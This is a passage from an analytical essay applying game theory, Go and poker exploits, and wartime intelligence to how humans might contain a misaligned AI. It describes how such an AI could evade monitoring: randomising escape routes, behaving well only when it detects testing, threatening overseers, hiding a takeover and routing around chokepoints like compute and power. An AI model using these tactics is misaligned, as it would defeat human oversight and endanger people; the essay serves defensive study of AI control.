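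The AI in the two-route example could therefore tell the security team that it was going to toss a coin, and the team would be no better off. The same is true when one route is riskier than the other. Suppose a guard at the server catches the AI 80 percent of the time if it goes there, but a guard at the laptop catches it only 40 percent of the time. If the AI always used the laptop, the team would always watch the laptop and catch it 40 percent of the time. If the AI instead picks at random and uses the server one time in three, its risk falls to about 27 percent wherever the team stands. The team should also watch the server one time in three, because then the AI can't reduce its risk any further. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* studies the general problem, in which a smuggler picks a path through a network at random and an inspector picks a link to watch.

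A capable opponent can thus randomise wherever predictability would hurt it. An AI could choose its route and date at random, and humans who knew the exact odds would still have to guess. Learning which ones it had chosen would help them, as would finding something the AI couldn't leave to chance.

### Why chokepoints survive randomising

Suppose the server and the laptop both reach the outside world through one network cable. A team that watches the cable stops the AI with probability 1 − b, the same as if it had known the route. The team can do this without knowing the AI's next move, because it knows that every move that would work uses the cable. Choosing at random between the server and the laptop therefore doesn't help the AI.

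There may be no single point of this kind. If the team would have to block at least *k* links to cut the AI off, and one guard is equally effective at any of them, the guard should pick one of those *k* links at random. The team then stops the AI with probability (1 − b)/k. For the cable, *k* is 1, and for two separate routes, *k* is 2.

*Security Games in Network Flow Problems* (2016) finds the same structure in a related game, where one side sends goods through a network and the other disrupts links. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), the sender spreads its traffic to move as much as possible, and the disrupter targets the smallest set of links that would stop it. Both strategies can be worked out from a map of the network, so the disrupter doesn't need to know which path any particular shipment will take. For AI, instrumental convergence is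 supposed to provide part of the equivalent map, and the chokepoint usually proposed is computing power.

A link that looks vital may still have a close substitute. In an example from *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (2010), an evader can reach its target by four routes, which score 9, 8, 8 and 8.01, where lower is better for the evader. Removing the most important link closes both of the routes that score 8, but the evader can still take the one that scores 8.01. A security team could make the same mistake if it watched a network cable but forgot that a contractor's laptop also had a mobile connection. Defenders can't judge a chokepoint by the opponent's current preferences, because they need to know how much worse off the opponent would be without it.

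A chokepoint also doesn't make the opponent any weaker. If the AI gets past a guard nine times in ten, a team watching the cable stops it only one time in ten. Unplugging the cable would work better, but the company would lose whatever the AI was doing for it over the network.

Defenders can't act on some of the behaviour they can predict. An AI planning a treacherous turn has no reason to randomise its early good behaviour, because a safe AI would behave the same way. An AI's predictability is a weakness only where some response would damage a dangerous AI's plans more than it damages everything else.

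### Committing in public

Humans who prepare for a dangerous AI would have to act first, and the AI could read about what they had done. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding.

In a zero-sum game, the best strategy to commit to in public is the same cautious mixture of moves that von Neumann's theorem describes. Ahrenbach's rule that no human move may depend on secrecy is therefore less of a handicap than it sounds. For example, a company can publish how often it inspects each server, as long as nobody can find out which server it will inspect next.

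In other games, the leader can gain by going first. Conitzer illustrates this with a small abstract game, which could represent a company deciding whether to audit an AI's work. The company gets 3 if the AI behaves and 1 if it misbehaves, and an audit costs the company 1. The audit comes too late to undo any harm. The AI gets 1 if it behaves and is audited, or if it misbehaves and isn't audited, and otherwise gets 0. The first number in each cell is the company's payoff.

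| | AI misbehaves | AI behaves |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Audit | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the company skips the audit, because skipping gives it 1 more whatever the AI does. The AI expects this and misbehaves, so the company gets 1. If the company can commit to auditing, the AI behaves and the company gets 2. The company can do better by committing to audit 51 percent of the time. The AI then gets 0.51 on average for behaving and 0.49 for misbehaving, so it behaves, and the company gets an average of 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

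The company can't get this result just by promising to audit. As Conitzer points out, a leader who has only stated an intention will want to back out, and the follower will expect that. Proposals to deter an AI with threats have the same problem. If a company would lose money by carrying out a threatened shutdown, it may need a mechanism that triggers the shutdown without a further decision, like the automatic threats Ahrenbach suggests.

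Security services have put these ideas into practice. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes software that set random schedules for police checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport, and a similar system that assigned air marshals to American flights. Attackers who watched the airport for months could learn how often dogs patrolled each terminal, but not where the dogs would be the next day.

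Defenders often can't tell whether an attacker has seen their guard schedule. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of games they don't need to know, because the best schedule to commit to in public is also a sound choice against an attacker who hasn't seen it. The proof assumes that the attacker strikes only one target and that guards are always free to skip some of the places on their schedule. When the attacker could strike several targets at once, the result failed in a relatively large number of games. An AI that could run many copies of itself would be able to do this, so a company defending against one would have more reason to find out what it had observed.

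### Running a copy of the opponent

Defenders might be able to run a copy of an AI to see what it will do, which they usually can't do with a human opponent. In the main example of *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Alice can let a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 of savings with an AI. If Bobble is honest, they each gain $25,000, but if it isn't, the AI takes all her savings. Bobble does best by cheating anyone who trusts it, so Alice keeps her money in the bank and neither gains anything.

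Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. If she always paid, Bobble would always be honest, and she would be wasting her money. The game has an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time, while Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. A simulation has a 7 percent chance of saving her from a $100,000 loss, so it is worth exactly the $7,000 she pays for it. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Both are better off because Alice can simulate the AI.

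In a zero-sum game, the option to simulate the opponent never hurts the player who has it. Suppose one player picks a number from 1 to 100, and the other wins a dollar for guessing it but loses a dollar for missing. The guesser normally loses 98 cents per round on average, but would win every time with a free and accurate simulation of the picker.

Outside zero-sum games, simulating the other player can leave the simulator worse off, even when simulation takes no resources. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which the simulator would normally get 2 and the other player 1. If the other player knows that the simulator will see its choice, it can choose something that would otherwise be bad for it and rely on the simulator to pick its own best response. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2.

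A company that could read its AI's plans might be easier for the AI to threaten. The AI could adopt a plan to destroy the company's data unless the company gave it its own servers, and count on the company to find the plan and give in. The company would have less reason to believe the same threat if the AI only put it in words. The danger arises because a conflict between humans and an AI isn't purely zero-sum. Both sides could lose from a fight, so each has something to threaten the other with.

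A simulation may also reveal only the odds of each move, because an AI could choose its moves using a physical source of random numbers that a copy couldn't reproduce. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. In rock-paper-scissors, knowing a robot's next move lets you win, but knowing only that it plays each move a third of the time doesn't help.

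They find that using simulation to learn the odds that an opponent will cooperate doesn't help in a simple trust game either. Bob asks Alice to let his robot invest her money. She gains $20,000 if it cooperates and loses $100,000 if it steals. Once Alice has paid to learn the odds, she will trust any robot that cooperates at least 83 percent of the time, the rate at which she expects to break even on the investment. Bob therefore has no reason to offer her a more reliable robot. Alice then can't recover the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't pay for it and refuses the deal, as she would if she couldn't simulate the robot.

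Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially, with a gain of $10,000 and a possible loss of $25,000. Bob then has to keep the robot cooperating about 88 percent of the time, or she will switch to the safer arrangement, which earns him less. If the simulation is cheap enough, both of them profit. Similarly, a company that can give an AI limited access, not just full access or none, can use even a rough estimate of how likely the AI is to cooperate when deciding how much access to allow.

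### Where the assumptions fail for a real AI

These games assume that each side knows what the other wants. Korzhyk and colleagues call this "at best an approximation of the truth", and admit that defenders generally don't know an attacker's payoffs exactly. Errors about those payoffs can leave the defender much worse off. In the audit game, suppose that the AI values undetected misbehaviour at 3 instead of 1. It will then behave only if the company audits at least 75 percent of the time. A company that audits 51 percent of the time, believing this to be enough, gets 0.49 on average instead of the 2.49 it expected, which is less than if it had never audited. The two-route game is less sensitive to such errors, because the team can use its cautious mixture without knowing why the AI wants to escape. The mixture is designed for whichever route would be worst for the team.

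The games also assume that both sides know all the possible moves. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024), for example, assumes that both players know the network, the chance of detection at each point and everything the other player could do. An AI that is cognitively uncontainable, in Arbital's sense, would break this assumption, because it could make moves the defender hadn't considered, and the guarantees of the defender's strategy don't cover those. If the AI had found a third way out, a team that divided its time perfectly between the server and the laptop would never catch it, and the cable would be a chokepoint only if the third way also ran through it.

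Ignorance of this kind can also favour the defender. *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* assumes the evader knows less about the network than the people trying to stop it. An AI that had just started looking for a way out might not know which servers the team was watching, or that the laptop belonged to someone on the security staff. The defender's advantage would shrink as the AI learned more.

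The assumption that an opponent's behaviour is fixed is perhaps the most dangerous one, because ordinary testing depends on it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that thinks its new coding assistant is 50 percent likely to be misaligned. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if the assistant never plants a security flaw, uses it for 10,000 real tasks. If a misaligned assistant planted flaws in 1 percent of tasks regardless of the circumstances, it would almost certainly fail the tests, and the chance that an assistant that passed was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

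A strategic assistant that could tell tests from real work would behave perfectly in every test, and the company would learn nothing about its intentions. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that if simulations resemble an AI's usual surroundings closely enough, the AI may be unable to tell whether it is in one. A misaligned assistant that couldn't tell tests from real work would have to sabotage both at the same rate. If it gained nothing from honest work, its best rate would be about 1 in 1,000. It would then have only a 37 percent chance of passing the tests, and if it passed, it would plant about ten flaws in the 10,000 tasks, instead of the hundred that a 1 percent rate would produce.

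This result depends on the assistant never finding a reliable clue that a task is real. If it knows that real work will probably contain something no test could, such as a news event from after its release, it can behave perfectly until it sees one. The company would then learn no more from a million tests than from a thousand. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that some sabotage might look like honest work, and evaluators would miss it even if the assistant couldn't recognise a test. The company would then do better to spend its money on making the tests more realistic and the flaws easier to detect than on running more tests.

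## Have weaker sides beaten stronger ones by knowing their plans?

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and Go programs have since improved so much that professionals no longer expect to beat them without a handicap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to play against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The trained program loses to human amateurs, but it wins almost every game against KataGo because it has learned how KataGo responds to certain positions.

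### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo picks its moves with a neural network and a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search looks ahead from those suggestions. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang and colleagues could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but they didn't use the numbers inside the network. They also worked with a frozen copy, which didn't learn from its losses. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access to it.

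Go programs usually train by playing against themselves. The attacking program instead played about a million games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then later ones, and finally the strongest version, which was allowed more and more search as training went on.

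The first trick this method produced relied on passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and left stones scattered around the rest of the board. KataGo, which put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent, passed. The attacker then passed too and won, because the scoring rules gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games this way when KataGo played without search, but the trick stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

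The researchers repeated the training against the repaired version of KataGo and got a different attack. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

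Training this attacker took 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and less than 2 percent as many games. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72 percent of 50 games.

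Humans can use the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

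Everyone knew KataGo's goal and general strategy, but that knowledge had not helped anyone beat it. Players had also practiced against it for years without finding this weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. The attackers succeeded because they could find out how KataGo would reply in any position.

### Repairing the program

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with the ring. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the same version when that version used 4,096 visits.

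Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was Wu's, which by then had run for much longer. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network's design. They then trained new attackers against each result.

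| Repair | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
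| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each repair made the program harder to exploit, as the 4 percent in the sixth row shows, but none made it safe. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Humans can barely tell them apart and find them all equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one variation still lost to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, because training only against opponents that play as it does gives a program little incentive to explore such positions.

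Training a program to resist one known attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. A weakness that humans find may therefore not last long once the other side knows about it. The attackers could keep winning because they always got a copy of the repaired program to practise on. If Wu had kept his new versions private, the attackers would have had to guess which variation of the attack still worked.

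### The world champion's preparation

A human beat KataGo again in July 2026, this time without a trick. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match in Seoul 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reports that he prepared by playing an AI of similar strength. At first he won no games, even with the handicap, but he won more as he practised. He put his chances of winning below 10 percent if a game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70 percent if he could take it into the endgame, so he planned to avoid fighting.

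KataGo upset this plan with its second move of the match, an approach to one of Shin's corners that humans rarely play. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought the move was a mistake that lost about one point, but said it "made all of my preparation over the past month useless." He lost. KataGo hadn't studied Shin or changed its strategy to beat him, but had simply played a move he didn't expect.

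Shin's knowledge of KataGo's habits was more useful in the second game. KataGo opened with one of the long sequences that AI programs have made standard since 2016. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, and that by the end of the sequence a quarter of the board was settled. That left fewer places where he could go wrong. He also abandoned his plan and started a fight in the centre, after checking that he had enough time left to calculate it. He won by 4.5 points.

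In the third game KataGo began with a corner move that it had often played in practice games, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026), and Shin won by 11.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 percent. It started at 99 percent because of the handicap, so he had to hold a winning position, which is still very hard against KataGo. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating it regularly with two stones. Three games are too few to show how much his preparation added to a head start worth about 18 points. Shin is a much better player than Pelrine, but he needed extra stones to win by ordinary play, whereas Pelrine could give away nine stones and still win because he knew of a specific flaw.

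### Poker against a program that repaired itself

In January 2017, four professional poker players spent 20 days in a Pittsburgh casino playing two-player Texas Hold'em, with no limit on bets, against Libratus, a program by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University. According to Communications of the ACM, Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand) per hundred hands across 120,000 hands. HPCwire's *CMU Paper Reveals Libratus Winning Poker Strategy* (2017) puts its winnings at $1.8 million in chips.

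The professionals mainly tried to find weaknesses in the program, and they pooled what they found. Tribune-Review's *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (2017) reports that they spent hours on the match each night. They had good reason to expect weaknesses. Poker with unlimited bets has too many possible situations for a computer to solve completely, so Libratus had worked out its basic strategy for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes. A player who bet an unusual amount could take the game outside that simplified version.

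Libratus had two defences against this. When an opponent made a bet that its basic strategy didn't cover, it worked out a new strategy for the rest of the hand that took the bet into account. It also improved the basic strategy during the match. According to Carnegie Mellon University, one part of the program analysed the sizes of the professionals' bets to detect possible holes in the strategy. It filled these holes overnight, so the professionals' attempts to exploit a weakness helped the program to find and remove it. GeekWire's *Libratus AI program bested professional poker players no limit Texas Hold'em* quotes Jimmy Chou, one of the four professionals, as saying in a video, "It's been taxing on us to try to find weaknesses."

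Sandholm's team designed Libratus to play something close to von Neumann's cautious mixture, so the professionals had little to exploit even before any repairs. The team chose not to have it look for mistakes in the professionals' play, because that would have left it open to exploitation, as Even was in matching pennies.

We can't tell from the match how much the nightly repairs mattered, because the same professionals never played a version of Libratus without them. The professionals also had far less opportunity to learn than the Go attackers did, since they couldn't run a copy of Libratus or check how it would play a given hand. Chance has a large effect on individual hands, so a player who wins with an odd bet has to try it many times before he can tell whether he has found a weakness or been lucky. By then, Libratus may have removed the weakness.

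### Chess with extra pieces

A weaker player who can't find a flaw may still win with enough extra material. The blogger titotal tried to find out how much in *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an experiment against the chess program Stockfish 14. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the weaker player's expected score depends on the gap *D* between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

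titotal had a rating of about 1100, typical of a casual player, and titotal gives Stockfish's as 3549. The gap of 2,449 points implies a score of about 1 in 1.3 million, and titotal thought that the true chance was probably even lower.

Stockfish then played without one of its rooks. titotal drew after about 20 games and won after about 30 more. In the winning game, a lucky opening let titotal trade off most of the pieces, which left Stockfish fewer to attack with. titotal then won an endgame with a knight on each side and two extra pawns. The extra rook, usually counted as worth five pawns, had improved titotal's odds from more than a million to one against to one win in about fifty games.

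Practice presumably helped, since titotal could start again after every loss and Stockfish didn't learn from its wins. The way Stockfish chooses moves may have helped more. It assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so it gives no value to a trap that any strong program would avoid, even if an amateur would fall into it. Shin noticed something similar in KataGo, which didn't take desperate risks when it was behind.

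Other chess programs account for human error. LeelaQueenOdds starts without its queen, the most valuable piece, and plays on the assumption that its opponent is good but imperfect. In a comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a player rated around 2100 on the website Lichess reports beating Stockfish 16 on the first try with an extra rook, but describes getting "crushed" by LeelaQueenOdds from positions that should have been easy wins. Another commenter suggests that titotal's result depended on Stockfish assuming perfect play.

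This evidence comes from one amateur's games and a few readers' reports rather than a controlled study, but it does show that how much extra material the weaker side needs depends on more than the difference in skill. It also depends on whether the stronger side tries to exploit the weaker side's mistakes. Knowing that Stockfish plays as if its opponents were perfect helps an amateur because some risks are then smaller than they look. The same amateur would lose badly by expecting LeelaQueenOdds to play the same way.

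### Midway and Crete

Defenders in two Second World War battles learned the enemy's plan in advance by decrypting messages. The Americans won at Midway in June 1942, but the British and their allies lost Crete in May 1941.

Japan had a much larger fleet in the Pacific than the United States when it set out to capture Midway, a small island with an American airfield. American codebreakers worked out where the attack would come, roughly when, and with which ships. To confirm the target, they had the base there send an uncoded message that its water plant had failed, then read a Japanese message saying the target was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz positioned his three available aircraft carriers north-east of the island to wait. Japan had spread its ships over a wide area and sent only four carriers against Midway. American aircraft sank all four, and the United States lost one.

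On Crete, General Bernard Freyberg knew from messages decrypted at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, that German troops would arrive by air. He had more men than the Germans landed, but they were short of radios and heavy weapons, and the last British fighter planes had left the day before the invasion. German paratroopers suffered heavy losses on the first day, but that night a New Zealand battalion withdrew from the hill above the airfield at Maleme. The Germans took the airfield and began flying in reinforcements, and within two weeks they held the island.

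The military historian John Keegan used both battles in *Intelligence in War* to argue that knowledge of the enemy matters less than people think. He wrote that in combat "willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge", and concluded that force decides wars. Crete fits this thesis well, because the defenders had nearly all the information they could have wanted and still lost. Keegan thought people gave intelligence too much credit even at Midway, which seems to contradict his thesis. Knowing the plan put the American carriers in the right place, but the Americans still had to sink the Japanese ships. The dive-bombers that did most of the damage arrived while Japanese fighters were busy with an earlier attack by torpedo planes, and some of the dive-bombers had found the Japanese carriers only by following a lone destroyer.

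Keegan's critics accept that information can't sink ships but reject his conclusion. In *A fight between spies and might*, a Los Angeles Times review, the strategist Edward Luttwak credits advance knowledge of the Japanese plans with making up for the US Navy's weakness after Pearl Harbor. He also thinks Keegan stretches his argument beyond reason when he applies it to the German submarine campaign. The submarines' biggest problem was finding ships to attack in an enormous ocean. Gregory Elder, in *Intelligence in War: It Can Be Decisive*, argues that inferior forces have repeatedly won when their leaders had accurate intelligence.

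Keegan also chose cases that suited his thesis, and Alistair Horne notes that Keegan openly admitted to a prejudice against spying. Even a fair selection of a few battles couldn't establish how often intelligence wins wars. The two-route example suggests that force and foreknowledge multiply each other's effect, though both sides of this dispute treat them as competing explanations. Nimitz had a force that could beat four carriers if it met them at the right place and time, so the codebreakers' work was extremely valuable to him. If he had had one carrier instead of three, he might have lost even with the same intelligence.

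The defenders of Crete came close to winning, so a lack of force doesn't fully explain their defeat. Raymond Carr, reviewing Keegan in the Spectator, attributes the failure to the use of intelligence and writes that Freyberg lacked the German commanders' clarity of aim. Freyberg expected a landing by sea as well as by air, and kept many of his troops watching the coast during the battle for Maleme. Historians disagree about whether he misread the decrypts or held back from acting on them to hide that the British could read German messages. On either account, he knew the Germans' general method but put too few men at the airfield they most needed.

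In war, acting on intercepted messages often risks revealing that they are being read, and the enemy can then change its codes and plans. The Japanese went to Midway without knowing that the Americans were waiting. A misaligned AI, by contrast, could read published forecasts of what it would do.

### Would the same conditions hold against an AI?

Pelrine and Nimitz both knew much more than their opponents' general strategy. Pelrine knew how KataGo would respond to a particular shape, and Nimitz knew a place, a date and a list of ships. This is some evidence against relying on instrumental convergence alone, because that would leave humans closer to the position of Freyberg, who knew roughly what was coming but still had to choose which airfield to hold.

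Practice mattered most in the games. The Go attackers played a million games, while Shin needed months to go from losing every game to winning some. AI developers have an advantage over the Go attackers because they can read the numbers inside their models as well as run them. They can also put a model in the same situation thousands of times, resetting it after each attempt. Tseng and colleagues note that language models, like Go programs, fail badly on inputs designed to make them fail. Developers who keep looking will therefore probably keep finding weaknesses.

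But humans can't practise against an AI that doesn't exist yet, and practising on its weaker predecessors may not prepare them. Wang and colleagues found that an attack they had trained on an early, weak version of KataGo didn't work well against later ones. The finished ring attack also did much worse against two Go programs it hadn't been trained against, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Yet humans who understood the idea behind the attack could beat both programs, presumably because they could adjust it when an opponent responded differently. If the same is true of other AI systems, researchers would gain more from understanding why a model fails than from collecting inputs that make it fail.

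KataGo also played every practice game as it would have played a real one, but an AI that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently in tests. This is a more serious problem than lack of practice, because running more tests wouldn't solve it.

Whether an AI would adapt as Libratus did depends on how people build and use it. Companies usually keep a model's internal numbers fixed between releases, so a weakness in today's version will probably still be there tomorrow, as it was in the frozen copy of KataGo. But a language model can change its approach without new training. If an attempt fails during a long task, it can read the error message, write itself a note and try something else. An AI that kept such notes or shared them with other copies of itself could learn from humans' attempts to stop it, much as Libratus learned from the professionals' bets.

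The Go result also applies when humans are the ones defending. Suppose a company uses one AI to check all of another AI's work, and the AI being checked can submit as many pieces of work as it likes and see which ones pass. The checker is then in KataGo's position. It may be excellent on average and still have a blind spot that the other AI can find by trial and error, even if that AI is less capable overall. Human defenders would therefore need to keep changing their defenses.

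Nimitz had enough strength to act on what he knew, and Freyberg arguably did not. Pelrine hardly needed any strength, because the rules of Go let a weak player capture a large group as easily as a strong player can, and KataGo could win only by placing stones. Humans begin with a great deal of material, since they own the computers, the power stations and the armies. titotal's games suggest that an advantage of this kind can make up for a very large difference in skill, but that it may not be enough against an opponent that plays for human mistakes. An AI that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing would know much more than Stockfish does about the mistakes people make, so humans shouldn't expect their extra material to help them as much as a rook helped titotal.

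## What could humans do early with what they know?

Ahrenbach wants humans to treat their head start as their only chance to act. One move they can make is to delay the AI's arrival, which leaves time for other moves.

Ahrenbach's moves are physical, regulatory or game-theoretic. The chip locks, which halt work until someone enters a key, are physical. A treaty requiring every chip maker to fit them would be regulatory, as would a pause on development. The game-theoretic moves give the AI something to lose. Developers would train it to value its own survival, or some object that is easier to threaten, and set up a mechanism to destroy that object if a takeover began. Ahrenbach's example is a painting of a rubbish bin, kept on the Moon in a container that catches fire on a signal from Earth. He admits the AI might respond by kidnapping the people who hold the switches and keeping them alive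 in comas.

Developers who could make an AI care that much about a painting could presumably make it care about people instead. Ahrenbach raises this objection himself, and answers that a painting is simple, whereas people disagree about human values and don't know how to write them down. But even a simple goal may be hard to give an AI. The kind of training Karnofsky describes can reward a system for telling judges what they will believe, so it could also produce an AI that only acts as if it cared about the painting. Chip locks and treaties are safer because they don't depend on the AI's goals.

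Ahrenbach expects the AI to know about the locks, but he thinks they could still serve as tripwires if humans announced in advance that they would treat any attempt to remove one as evidence of a takeover. He worries that the AI would wait until people badly wanted something it could provide only with a lock removed, such as the solution to an important problem. He would therefore also prevent humans from making new moves once the AI exists, since it could trick or threaten them into harmful ones. However, this would stop them from correcting mistakes in their plan, and a plan made before they had seen the AI would probably contain some.

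### A conflict that nobody announces

Ahrenbach was extending Thane Ruthenis's essay *Humanity vs AGI Will Never Look Like Humanity vs AGI* (2023), which gives reasons to doubt that humans would use a head start well. Ruthenis argues that the conflict would be covert. The AI would always have a respectable explanation for gathering resources, and it would stay useful to somebody, so shutting it down would always do obvious harm. People who call for drastic action look foolish if they turn out to be wrong, and most people would rather seem calm. Ruthenis thinks a society that is 90 percent sure an AI is dangerous would act very differently from one that is 99 percent sure.

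He also doubts that humans would unite against an AI. It could appeal to a particular social movement, or offer a dictator tactical advice in return for shelter. If its existence became a major political issue in the United States, he expects about half of the country's politicians to support the AI immediately. He thinks humans lose once the AI is too firmly established for them to remove, which could happen long before most people notice a conflict.

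The *Infinite Potential* exercises run by RAND, an American policy research institute, give some idea of how officials might cope. In one exercise, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. According to RAND, they learned about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and they never learned the agents' motives. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. Real advisers might wait much longer than a week for an answer, and an AI that wanted to stay hidden would try to make the evidence point to a human enemy.

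A reader of Ruthenis's essay asks why a powerful AI would bother to hide when an open attack would be quicker. The question is fair for an AI strong enough to win openly, but the head start concerns the time before an AI is that strong. Another reader points out that humans would have AIs on their side too, and that AIs of different origins would find it hard to coordinate a betrayal. Someone replies that the most capable AIs will probably all be copies or variants of a single model.

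If Ruthenis is right, any plan that requires the world to recognise an enemy and unite against it is likely to fail. A rule that sellers must record every large chip purchase doesn't require anyone to recognise an enemy, because it applies to all buyers all the time. Somebody still has to pass the rule, but that should be easier while no AI can lobby against it.

### What a takeover would need

The usual candidates for chokepoints are computing power, electricity, money, human helpers, laboratories, and factories. An AI could do without some of these more easily than others.

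An AI needs computers to run on, and a takeover by hundreds of millions of copies, as Karnofsky imagines, would need a great many of the best ones. Governments could require sellers of advanced chips to record their customers, and require companies that rent out computers to check who is renting. Locks like Ahrenbach's would let people withhold computing power even after a sale, but only on chips made with the locks inside. An AI could reduce the computing power it needs by running fewer copies or finding more efficient methods, or it could steal small amounts of time on many ordinary machines. Training a more capable successor takes far more computation than running one copy, so records of chip sales would help more in finding a secret training project than in finding an AI in hiding. There is also usually no single machine to switch off, since models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run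 across several data centres, as Vox points out.

Those data centres need electricity all the time, and humans can cut it off without understanding the AI. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) suggests cutting the power to a group of data centres, or to a region, wherever humans can identify the targets. An AI that expected this could spread its copies over several countries, rely on backup generators for a while, and eventually build its own solar panels. Cutting the power to a region would also cut it to hospitals and water pumps, so officials would hesitate. Engineers could make the decision easier by giving large data centres separate connections to the grid, with switches that people operate by hand. This would be cheap to do while a data centre is being built.

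Money would buy an AI most of what it needed. Banks already check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, but an AI could use the accounts of people who worked for it, and might earn a good income openly. Ruthenis expects AIs to be profitable and to gain more independence as a result. One of his readers asks why people wouldn't train competing AIs that did the same work without taking a share. Another answers that people would try, but would eventually settle for imperfect AIs because they were so useful. Money is probably the weakest of the five chokepoints, since an AI that can steal computing time or persuade people to help it needs much less money.

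Human helpers matter most while machines still need people to repair them. Vermeer assumes that an AI able to threaten humanity might be able to survive without human maintainers. An AI that couldn't would have to keep technicians, electricians and truck drivers working for it, whether or not they knew who their employer was. Governments could require companies that hire people remotely to prove that a human is in charge, and could pay rewards to workers who report suspicious jobs. These measures would miss helpers who had been told a convincing story and those who knew the truth and didn't mind. An AI would also stop needing these workers once robots could do the repairs, so the value of the measures depends on how quickly robotics advances.

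A takeover might also need a laboratory to make a biological weapon, or factories to replace worn-out chips. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. But an AI could split an order between suppliers or hire a laboratory that didn't ask what the work was for. It could also wait for people to build automated factories for their own reasons, and then take control of them.

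An AI could get around all five chokepoints by waiting, because people may give it, for good commercial reasons, control that they would never let it steal. A company that relies on one AI to run its data centres, pay its suppliers and hire its staff has given up control of three chokepoints without any breach of security, so checks for theft and fraud wouldn't detect it. To keep control of a chokepoint, humans would have to turn down some useful arrangements, such as letting the AI that uses a data centre also control its power supply.

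### Trying to stop an AI after it has spread

Vermeer considers what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, if an AI had already copied itself around the world and threatened humanity. Each of the three options he examines would do a great deal of damage or might fail.

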